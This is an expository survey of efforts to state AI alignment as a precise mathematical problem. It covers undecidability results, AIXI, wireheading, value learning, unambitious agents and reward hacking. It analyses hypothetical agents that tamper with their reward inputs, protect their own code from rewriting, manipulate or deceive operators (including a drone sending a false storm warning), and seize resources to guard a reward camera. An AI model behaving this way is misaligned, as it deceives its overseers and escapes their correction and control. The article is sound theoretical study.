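# Attempts to state AI alignment as a precise mathematical problem

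## What a precise statement of the alignment problem would need

AI alignment is the problem of making a capable AI system pursue what the people it serves intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who put a purpose into a machine should be sure it is the one they really want. Most current work is engineering, in which developers train models on human judgements of their answers, then test and monitor the result. A smaller line of work seeks a formalization, which would define the problem's key terms mathematically so that a proof or a counterexample could settle it.

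In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano informally defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns motive, so a system that believes H likes apples and buys some is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. Nobody knows how to determine what a machine is trying to do. It may not be trying to achieve the objective that training optimized, just as humans do not spend their lives trying to maximize reproductive fitness, although evolution optimized them for it. Christiano thought "what H wants" was harder to define than "trying".

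Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is a precise statement: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians agree on what "even", "prime" and "sum" mean. A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, and a computer could check that no two primes add up to that number.

Hilbert's decision problem is the usual example of a loose question that mathematicians made precise. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would take any statement of first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and" and "for all", and determine whether it is valid. Mathematicians could have recognized such a procedure if someone had found one, even though "procedure" had no definition in 1928. But they needed a definition to prove that none exists, because that is a claim about all procedures. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied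 a definition in 1936. Turing's was an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. He proved that no such machine can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt, and a negative answer to Hilbert's question followed.

No theorem proves that Turing's definition of computability is the right one. Mathematicians accepted it because they found his analysis of a person calculating with pencil and paper persuasive, and because Church's very different definition turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Alignment is at an earlier stage than Hilbert's question was, because people could not recognize an aligned system even if they saw one. A system that wants what its operator wants may give the same answers in every test as one that is waiting for a chance to act on different goals.

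### Four tests

Four tests separate a statement like Goldbach's from one like Christiano's.

A precise statement needs *fixed terms*, meaning that every important word has a definition two strangers would apply in the same way. Symbols alone do not achieve this. The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* gives the example of a philosopher who designs a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move, writes that quantity as a Greek letter, and discovers only while coding that he does not know how to compute it. The article proposes requiring pseudocode that would run on an impossibly large computer and contains no unexplained oracle.

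A precise statement of the alignment problem would need a checkable answer, so that someone who disagrees with the proposer about AI could still judge a solution. A person who thinks machine takeover is nonsense and a person who expects it within five years would accept the same proof of Goldbach's conjecture. They should likewise be able to accept the same alignment proof, even if they disagree about its importance. Work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report truthfully what it knows when people cannot check, uses a looser standard, in which critics describe scenarios that break a method.

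A precise statement of the problem should have no trivial solutions, meaning solutions that satisfy the wording but miss the point. For example, if the only requirement is that a machine harm nobody, a machine that does nothing meets it. A subtler case, from *unbounded analysis*, concerns how an agent could have good reason to approve a successor that it builds. This is easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but then the agent must be larger than its successor, and the interesting question was about successors at least as capable as their maker. One warning sign of a trivial solution is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to work out what the solution left out and add it as a requirement.

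The problem should also have a *bearing on real systems*, so that developers could learn something from a solution about the machines they build. This requirement is in tension with the other three. It is easy to invent a small game with precise rules and a hard question, but the results may not apply to a large neural network.

### Rice's theorem and the claims that alignment is undecidable

The exact wording of a question can reverse its answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their code looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Safety is such a property on almost any definition.

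The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a verifier V could sort all programs into safe and unsafe, and let U be some unsafe program. Given any program M and input i, write a new program N that first runs M on i to the end and only then behaves like U. If M never halts, N stays silent forever, which is safe. If M halts, N is exactly as unsafe as U. V's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether M halts on i, and Turing proved that no program can do that in every case. (For anyone who counts eternal silence as unsafe, a safe program takes the place of U and the argument still goes through.)

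Write S for the set of safe programs. Rice's theorem rules out one thing:

a program V such that, for every program p, V(p) = 1 exactly when p is in S.

It does not rule out another:

a particular program p, together with a proof that p is in S.

The question "can one program check every program?" has precise terms and a checkable answer, and Rice's theorem showed in 1953 that the answer is no. But developers don't need to check every program, because they choose which ones to build. A program that prints "no" and stops is easy to prove harmless. Developers need to know whether they can build a useful program with such a proof, and Rice's theorem leaves that open.

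Most published impossibility claims are about what can be decided for every possible program. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, as a best case, that someone had already written perfect control strategies in a programming language, and argued from the halting problem that containment would still be incomputable. Yampolskiy also thinks powerful AI is uncontainable, but he noted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that their proof holds only for arbitrary programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes even this limited claim, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

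Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume a judge, a function J that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model always satisfies J. If a model always halts and takes inputs of L bits, one can in principle check all 2^L inputs, but this is infeasible in practice, since L = 1,000 gives about 10^301 of them. They also propose a method that takes less computation, which is to run the model, apply J to its output, and replace any output J rejects with a stock reply that J accepts. The combined system satisfies J by construction, whatever model it uses. It would also satisfy J if it gave the stock reply every time, so J alone does not rule out a trivial solution. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main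 practical difficulty is writing J.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects this solution. He allows that one can verify a single fixed system at a single moment, though perhaps not in any feasible time. But he argues that a generally intelligent system would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. This conclusion seems too strong. A machine that keeps the filter of Melo and colleagues fixed, and rewrites only the model behind it under a time limit, can keep changing its behaviour without ever violating J. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every self-modifying system, but a designer can choose a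 system whose safety is easier to verify.

Results about computing time have the same limit. Großmann reports a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks (every known method takes exponential time in the worst case) and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. He correctly adds that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

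*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, makes the boldest claim, calling alignment through machine learning a "fundamental logical contradiction". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot enumerate the rules of good behaviour, but that teaching a rule by example requires examples that cover it in every context, and producing those examples would require the enumeration. The argument depends on the claim that examples must cover every context, which is doubtful because a learner that needed an example of every case would not be generalizing. The open question is how well learners generalize.

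### Reasons for wanting a formal statement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, made the best-known case for stating the alignment problem precisely. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that when mistakes could be catastrophic, good test results are not enough. One also needs to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why it can be expected to solve it. The problem can be stated before the system exists, though the reasons to expect success cannot be known until afterward. MIRI tries to state the problem by asking what one would compute with unlimited computing power.

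"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" compares alignment to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal continuations. No computer could finish that search, and it took several further ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a practical program would be approximating. Alignment is still at Poe's stage, since nobody can write a program that would be a beneficial AI even on a computer larger than physics allows.

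If anything, the analogy makes alignment look better defined than it is. Poe lacked a method, but he knew what checkmate was, and any two players would have agreed on whether a position showed one. Alignment lacks both a method and an equivalent of checkmate. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, but reply that this order is dangerous when lives depend on the result. Their reply gives a reason to want the theory early, but doesn't show that anyone can develop it early.

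A more practical reason for a precise statement emerged in 2026, when AI systems began to prove serious mathematical results. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), many mathematicians thought the result good enough for the field's top journals. If proofs become easy to produce, the shortage will be of statements worth proving, and only a problem with fixed terms can go straight to a machine. The no-coincidence conjecture, a claim about circuits that came out of alignment research, is an attempt to supply such a statement. Powerful provers also make a badly drafted statement a more serious problem, because their search is likely to find any trivial answer that the wording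 allows.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students and moved his research towards AI safety. He thinks mathematicians can help prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. Such a proof first requires a definition of "unintended".

### Whose intentions, and in what vocabulary

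A precise statement of the alignment problem would need to say whose intentions count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the standard description of alignment "does not specify what or whose values" are the target. He borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party delegates a task to another, and locates misalignment along three axes: how well the formal objective captures the real one, how much the people in charge can observe, and which people count. A system can do well on two of these and fail on the third. In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by the software have the least ability to get it corrected. He concludes that alignment is mainly a governance problem for institutions to manage over time.

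One partial reply is to leave H as a variable. Theorems about optimization do not specify which function to optimize, and a theorem about alignment could likewise hold for any operator whose preferences have a certain form. The choice of operator then becomes a political question outside the theorem, much as Melo and colleagues leave J to others. This works less well when H is a group. Großmann cites Eckersley's 2018 use of impossibility results from social choice theory, under which no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement for combining people's preferences. He also points out that the target can change, and that AI systems may help to change it. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, exactly as its makers wished. If Transformers later caused great harm, a definition based on outcomes would retroactively classify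 that AI as misaligned. A precise statement therefore has to specify whose intentions count and at what time.

Most formalizations take the rest of their vocabulary from decision theory and reinforcement learning. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is a rule that determines what it does after each possible history of observations. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and these numbers are added up over time. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible on average. Reward can increase when utility does not. For example, an agent that tampers with its own sensors may raise its reward without improving the outcome. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before it has any evidence, and a simplicity prior gives simpler hypotheses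 more weight.

An agent's setting is usually a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent sees the state, as a chess player sees the board. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, it sees only clues to the state, as a poker player does, and must keep updating the probability of each state it might be in.

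Gordon Worley made an early attempt to state alignment in these terms. He first considered requiring the AI and humanity to have the same utility function, U_A = U_H, and dropped that as too strict, since an AI may have preferences about things to which people are indifferent. His next proposal was that A is aligned with H over a set of choices X if, for all x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

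This condition is short and its terms are fixed, so its faults are easy to find. If U_A gives every choice the same number, the condition holds, so an AI with no preferences counts as aligned. The condition also requires A to be indifferent between x and y whenever H is, which Worley wanted to avoid. Replacing both "≤" signs with "<" fixes both problems.

A deeper problem remains, because two agents can rank outcomes identically and still disagree about gambles. Let H value disaster at 0, the present at 9 and utopia at 10, and let A value them at 0, 1 and 10. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, but if offered an even chance of utopia or disaster in place of the present, H refuses (an average of 5 against a certain 9) and A accepts (5 against 1). Including gambles in X solves this, but the condition then requires the two utility functions to be identical except for their scale and zero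 point, which is nearly the requirement that Worley had set aside as too strict.

Worley took a different approach. He argued that people's preferences are too inconsistent for any utility function, so he replaced the functions with bare orderings. He then replaced the shared set of choices with each party's own "noemata", a term from phenomenology for the objects of conscious thought. He noticed that an AI could satisfy one version of the statement by keeping a very crude model of what people value. In his final statement, the AI has to learn H's values, and H has to know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. This is closer to what people mean by alignment than the inequality was, but nobody could compute it, and it assumes that any true AI will be conscious.

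## AIXI, a fully defined agent that maximizes reward

Worley's conditions compare an AI's utility function with a person's but leave the AI itself undefined. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already defined an AI agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world, learns by acting, and chooses actions to maximize the reward it expects. No computer could run it, but it is still the nearest thing in AI to Shannon's perfect chess player, because Hutter specified exactly what it would compute with unlimited computing power.

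### The equation

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles numbered 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward r_k. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing a_k in one line:

a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q in Q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

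The line is easiest to read from the right. A program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. It runs on a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. Each q is a hypothesis about the whole world outside the agent. Q is the set of programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce the future under consideration. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this form of simplicity prior in 1964, and it keeps every hypothesis that the evidence allows.

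The square brackets hold the reward the agent would collect from now until cycle m, the end of its life. Each Σ averages over what the world might do next, and each max picks the agent's best action. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it considers an opponent's replies instead of chance outcomes.

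Suppose one cycle remains and the agent can press a left or a right button. Only two programs fit the past. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for left and nothing for right. The other is 12 bits long and gives nothing for left and 1 for right. The 10-bit program has four times the weight, so the agent gives the two programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and presses left. If the 12-bit program gave 5 for right, the expected rewards would be 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, and the agent would press right even though that program is less likely. If more cycles remained, AIXI would drop the program that didn't match the reward it received. It learns only by dropping programs in this way.

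AIXI is uncomputable because it would have to determine which programs never print their next symbol, and Turing's halting result shows that no program can do this in general. Hutter calls the agent limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nothing would indicate when it had settled. Researchers have built rough approximations, including MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

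### What "optimal" means for AIXI

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the equation into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on machine intelligence, provided that the environment is computable and the time horizon is fixed. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

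Both claims look weaker once the choice of universal machine U is considered. Universal machines are in effect programming languages, and a program that is short in one may be long in another. For pure prediction the choice hardly matters. A fixed-length compiler can translate between any two languages, so the choice adds at most a constant number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

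Their construction starts from any computable policy π, however foolish, such as pressing the same button forever. Let ξ be the ordinary weighted mixture of all worlds, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let ν be a world that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π and pays nothing, forever, once the agent departs from it. Now choose a machine whose prior is

½ν + (ε/2)ξ, for some small number ε.

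While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their weights, which stay at 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε). An agent that departs from π gets no reward in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π if it expects to earn more than ε by doing so. With ε = 0.01, it will stick to any routine that it expects to earn more than one per cent of the maximum.

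Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic. With it, an agent that fully meets the definition of AIXI scores close to the lowest possible intelligence on the original scale. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores within ε of the maximum. Requiring short compilers to and from some standard machine does not exclude such machines. For ε = 0.01, the compiler that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 bits, and the compiler in the other direction is short whenever π is simple. Leike and Hutter also point out that the choice of standard machine would itself be arbitrary.

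Pareto optimality doesn't help, because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival policy ever chooses a different action, some computable world gives a reward of 1 forever after the original policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's, so no rival can do at least as well in every world.

The underlying problem is that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may never learn what other actions would do. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores more, and its average performance over time approaches the best available, whichever machine supplies the prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard either. To meet it, BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and an agent can also meet it by entering a trap that even a good policy could not escape.

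### Controlling the reward instead of earning it

The equation has no term for what people want. A person who wants AIXI to do something has to arrange for r to be high when it is done, and AIXI receives r in the same way as it receives a camera image. Hutter imagined putting AIXI into a humanoid robot with a human teacher and listed what might happen, including "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward." He thought the robot would probably not hack its own reward system, because it would then die and lose later reward. He said most of these questions were unexplored, but a completely formal agent would let people settle them mathematically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the LessWrong entry *Delusion Box*.

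In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed a simple case. They placed between the agent and the world a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to change its own inputs before they arrive. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using one. If it sets the box to show a reward of 1, it can expect at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once

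P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent switches at this point or sooner. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. A higher honest reward raises this limit, but the limit stays below certainty as long as honest work gives less than the maximum reward.

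Ring and Orseau ran the same argument for three other agents. An agent with a fixed goal defined by its observations feeds itself the observations that count as success. An agent scored on correct predictions feeds itself predictable observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it can learn little from inputs it wrote itself. But that agent has no more reason than AIXI to serve its makers.

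Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In the case they analysed, where the only possible replacement was a "simpleton" program that earns no reward, the optimal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to preserve its own code. Hutter's point about death therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid careless tampering, but no reason to hold back if it can protect itself first. Ring and Orseau presented most of this as "statements" with "arguments" and did not claim full proofs.

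Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of over its inputs. An agent that values a person's health, as represented in its model, gains nothing by painting a healthy face on its camera. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That reply about accuracy is fair, but it is harder to find the part of a learned model that represents the person's health when the designer did not write the model.

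### The number on the box

The delusion box assumes that the agent already believes it can change its inputs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a capable agent would discover by experiment that it can. Cohen and Hutter summarized the argument in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The example assumes that the box measures goodness correctly, so that anything that goes wrong must have another cause.

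The agent's experience fits two hypotheses. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so ordinary experience can't show which hypothesis is true. But the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then remembers a reward equal to the number on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

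Even a small probability that the camera hypothesis is true can make tampering worth testing. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step from honest behavior and plans over a million steps. If the camera hypothesis is true, tampering gains an extra 0.4 per step, or 400,000 in total. A one-step test loses at most 1 unit of reward, so it is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above roughly 1 in 400,000. In AIXI's terms, the test stops being worthwhile only when the shortest program for the camera hypothesis is at least about 19 bits longer than the shortest program for the box hypothesis.

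The argument first requires an agent that considers both hypotheses and plans its actions to maximize reward. AIXI does this by definition, but many researchers doubt that trained neural networks do. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that it repeats whatever preceded reward, and the resulting network may not represent reward at all. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The objection doesn't affect the argument for agents that plan to maximize reward, but it means that whether the argument applies to real systems depends on what training produces.

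The argument also needs the agent to have no strong built-in conviction in favour of the box. A designer might try to supply one, and the 19-bit handicap required is not large. Each bit halves a probability, so a plan a thousand times longer would require only about 10 more bits. It is harder to say which hypotheses should carry the handicap, because the agent could also intervene at the cable, the memory cell that stores the reward, or the operator who maintains the camera, and each of these corresponds to a different set of programs. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior would stop the agent from experimenting with any of them, as long as the policy it enforced never touched the reward channel and earned enough reward. But the designer would then need a program for a policy that behaves well in every situation, and a designer who had such a program would not need AIXI.

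The test must also put little reward at risk, and the agent must be rational enough to see that it is worth making. Operators who watch for tampering and shut the agent down if they see it would make the test riskier. But for an agent planning over a million steps, even a test that risks a hundred steps of reward is worth making at a probability of 1 in 4,000. Monitoring therefore protects best against agents that plan over short periods.

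Finally, Cohen and Hutter claim that an agent trying to make its camera show a 1 forever can always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, and would leave none for human survival. This assumes that the agent has some way to gain that much power, that advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest, and that the agent cares about the distant future. An agent that maximizes reward over the next ten minutes may cover the camera, but it has little reason to build defenses around it. Cohen and Hutter suggest banning agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include people, and they ask researchers to design advanced agents that violate the argument's assumptions.

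### Uncertainty about values in place of reward

Daniel Dewey proposed removing the reward signal altogether. His *Learning What to Value* (2011), which the LessWrong entry *Value learning* summarizes, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. The agent looks ahead in the same way as AIXI, but it assigns to a complete history h of actions and observations the value

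Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

Here U stands for a utility function, no longer a machine. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything in h. If the agent covers its camera, it learns nothing more about which utility function is right, and the ones it already thinks likely may give a low score to a world where it covered the camera.

An example from *Value learners & wireheading* shows a weakness in the formula. A drone should deliver a sandwich to your home or your workplace, depending on where you are. If a home delivery scores 1, an office delivery scores 0.6 because the building is awkward, and you are equally likely to be at either place, the drone's expected score is 0.8. If it can send you a false storm warning that keeps you at home, its expected score rises to 1. The formula allows the false warning because the drone scores each future by the utility function that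 would be right in that future. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when agents of this kind have incentives like this and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids them.

The incentive disappears if the right utility function is a fixed fact that the agent can find out but not change. An agent's present probabilities for a fixed fact must equal the average of its later ones over what it might observe, so it can't expect to push them in a favourable direction. Somebody must still specify P(U | h), the rule that determines which observations count as evidence for which values. Assistance games do this by treating a person's behaviour as the evidence.

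Wyeth and Hutter found another problem that arises when a utility function replaces reward. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output after a finite time, which Leike and Hutter note can be read as the agent's death. Reward is zero from then on, but a utility function over whole histories needs a value for a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that it is just as natural to read the missing output as complete ignorance of what comes next, and calculates expected utility with methods designed for imprecise probabilities. How an agent values its own death can therefore depend on a technical choice that its designers may not notice they are making.

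### An agent that stops wanting power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) keeps the reward but restricts the agent's situation. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and works in episodes of fixed length. In each episode it maximizes only the reward the operator will enter before that episode ends. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are settled, so a plan to take over the world would gain the agent no reward.

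The remaining danger is that the agent models its reward incorrectly. If, in its best model, current reward depends on events outside the room, the agent has a reason to influence those events. The theorem shows that, with probability 1, the agent's best model eventually stops connecting reward to the outside world.

The theorem requires the agent's prior to give the true environment some probability and to penalize models heavily enough for using a lot of memory. It also requires that, among models that predict accurately, those that tie reward to the outside world need more memory than the best model that doesn't, since they have to simulate more of the world. Finally, the room must be as sealed as the mathematics assumes.

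The assumption about memory is plausible, but it is a claim about all sufficiently accurate models of the real world, and nobody can check it by inspection. The result also allows any finite number of episodes in which the agent wants something outside the room, and one might be enough to cause harm if the agent's message persuades the operator to carry out its plan. Even a perfectly unambitious agent could flatter or deceive the operator into entering a high reward before the door opens.

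Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also guarantee that the agent is useful, since a machine that never acted would count as unambitious too. A human mentor takes over for some episodes so that the agent can learn from the mentor's choices instead of by trying reckless actions itself. The probability of these episodes tends to zero, and in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

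### What the theory leaves out

AIXI stands outside the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game and interacts with it only through a screen and a controller. Emmy lives inside the game, so she is smaller than the world she reasons about and is made of the same material. She also has to worry about dangers inside herself, because a process she starts to solve a problem may become powerful and pursue its own goals. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but any real AI is in Emmy's position.

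By definition, AIXI considers only computable worlds. A world that contained AIXI would not be computable, so the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it exists inside its environment. It can learn that covering a camera changes its reward, because that is a regularity in its inputs, but it cannot represent that its decisions come from a machine that someone could damage or rewrite. Ring and Orseau had to change the framework to ask about mortality. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter turned several familiar complaints of this kind into theorems, concentrating on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. There is still no theory of agents that reason correctly about being part of the world.

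The theory doesn't represent people separately either. A program q that describes the world may include a human operator, but the equation treats her like any other part of the environment. No term in the definitions represents what she wants, and she can influence the agent's aims only through the reward r. Newer agents in this tradition keep that arrangement. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, does without explicit models of the environment and learns how much reward to expect from its actions, but it still receives the reward as an input.

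### The four tests

AIXI has more precisely defined terms than any verbal definition of alignment. Two people who agree on the machine U, the horizon and the sets of possible actions and observations will derive the same action, apart from ties. Their choice of U matters far more than early descriptions of AIXI as "parameter-free" suggested, but they can write it down. However, AIXI's definition has no term for the operator's intention.

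Researchers can also check answers within this theory. Leike and Hutter settled a question about optimality with a proof that someone indifferent to AI risk can follow, and the theorem about unambitious agents can be checked the same way. Neither result solves the alignment problem, because nobody has stated that problem in AIXI's terms. The closest candidate is the problem of finding an agent that earns as much reward as a person would and has no incentive to control the source of the reward. A proof could settle whether a particular agent meets both conditions, but a high reward would still show only that the operator had entered a high number.

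Trivial solutions have been a recurring problem. Every policy is Pareto optimal, and a suitable choice of universal Turing machine makes an agent that does nothing look intelligent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter avoided the problem by proving a lower bound on performance along with the safety result, as *unbounded analysis* recommends.

The theory's relevance to real systems is hard to judge, partly because AIXI is uncomputable. Closer approximations to Shannon's chess player play better chess, as their programmers want, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that closer approximations to AIXI are dangerous because they are better at maximizing reward. Developers of neural networks need to know whether training pushes their systems towards planning to maximize reward, and they can find out only by studying the networks.

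## Theorems about optimizing the wrong objective

Another line of work adds a term for what the operator wants, which AIXI lacks. It gives the person a true objective and the machine a measurable proxy for it, and treats the gap between them as the alignment problem. The mathematical question is when raising the proxy lowers the true objective. This can happen when an agent tampers with its reward signal, but also when the signal works exactly as designed.

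### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L numerical attributes, and a person's utility U increases with each of them. A resource limit C rules out some combinations of attributes, so once the limit is reached, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

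Suppose a company runs a recommendation system and cares about two attributes, ad revenue a and community well-being b. The limit is a + b ≤ 4, and true utility is

U = 2 − 2^(−a) − 2^(−b),

so each extra unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The proxy is ad revenue alone, and the system starts at a = 0 and b = 4.

| Ad revenue a (the proxy) | Well-being b | True utility U |
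|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the company had neglected revenue. Utility peaks when the two attributes are equal, and by a = 4 the gain is gone. If well-being can't fall below 0, utility ends where it started. If well-being can fall to −6, utility drops to −62, and each further unit of well-being lost roughly doubles the loss.

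Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved when this kind of loss is unavoidable. For any utility level u, however low, and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimizing the proxy will push utility to u or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states worth at least u form a bounded region ("compact" in the theorem). The example meets the condition because no amount of revenue makes up for very low well-being. If U were a + b, every state on the limit would be worth 4, however unequal a and b were, and the proxy would do no harm.

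The result therefore assumes that trade-offs get steadily worse and that the omitted attribute can fall very far. The first assumption is common in economics, but whether the second holds varies from case to case, and "without bound" overstates the danger when the floor is high. Under a simpler theorem in the same paper, which requires neither assumption, every omitted attribute ends at its floor if the machine's changes settle into a final state.

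The paper also analyses remedies. If the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility, but the machine must then know which attributes those are. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy. If the machine might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in the proxy, switching it off at once gives the best guaranteed outcome. If it wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, the person can always raise utility by naming the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. In the example, this means asking for revenue until a = 2 and then stopping. But the person has to know how much each attribute matters in the current state, which is much of the information the proxy left out.

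### Hackable proxies

A proxy may also cover everything people value and weigh it wrongly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a definition that covers both kinds of error. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ with

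J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if a change of policy that raises expected proxy reward can never lower expected true reward. The definition does not depend on how the machine searches for policies, because training methods are too poorly understood to predict which policies they will pass through.

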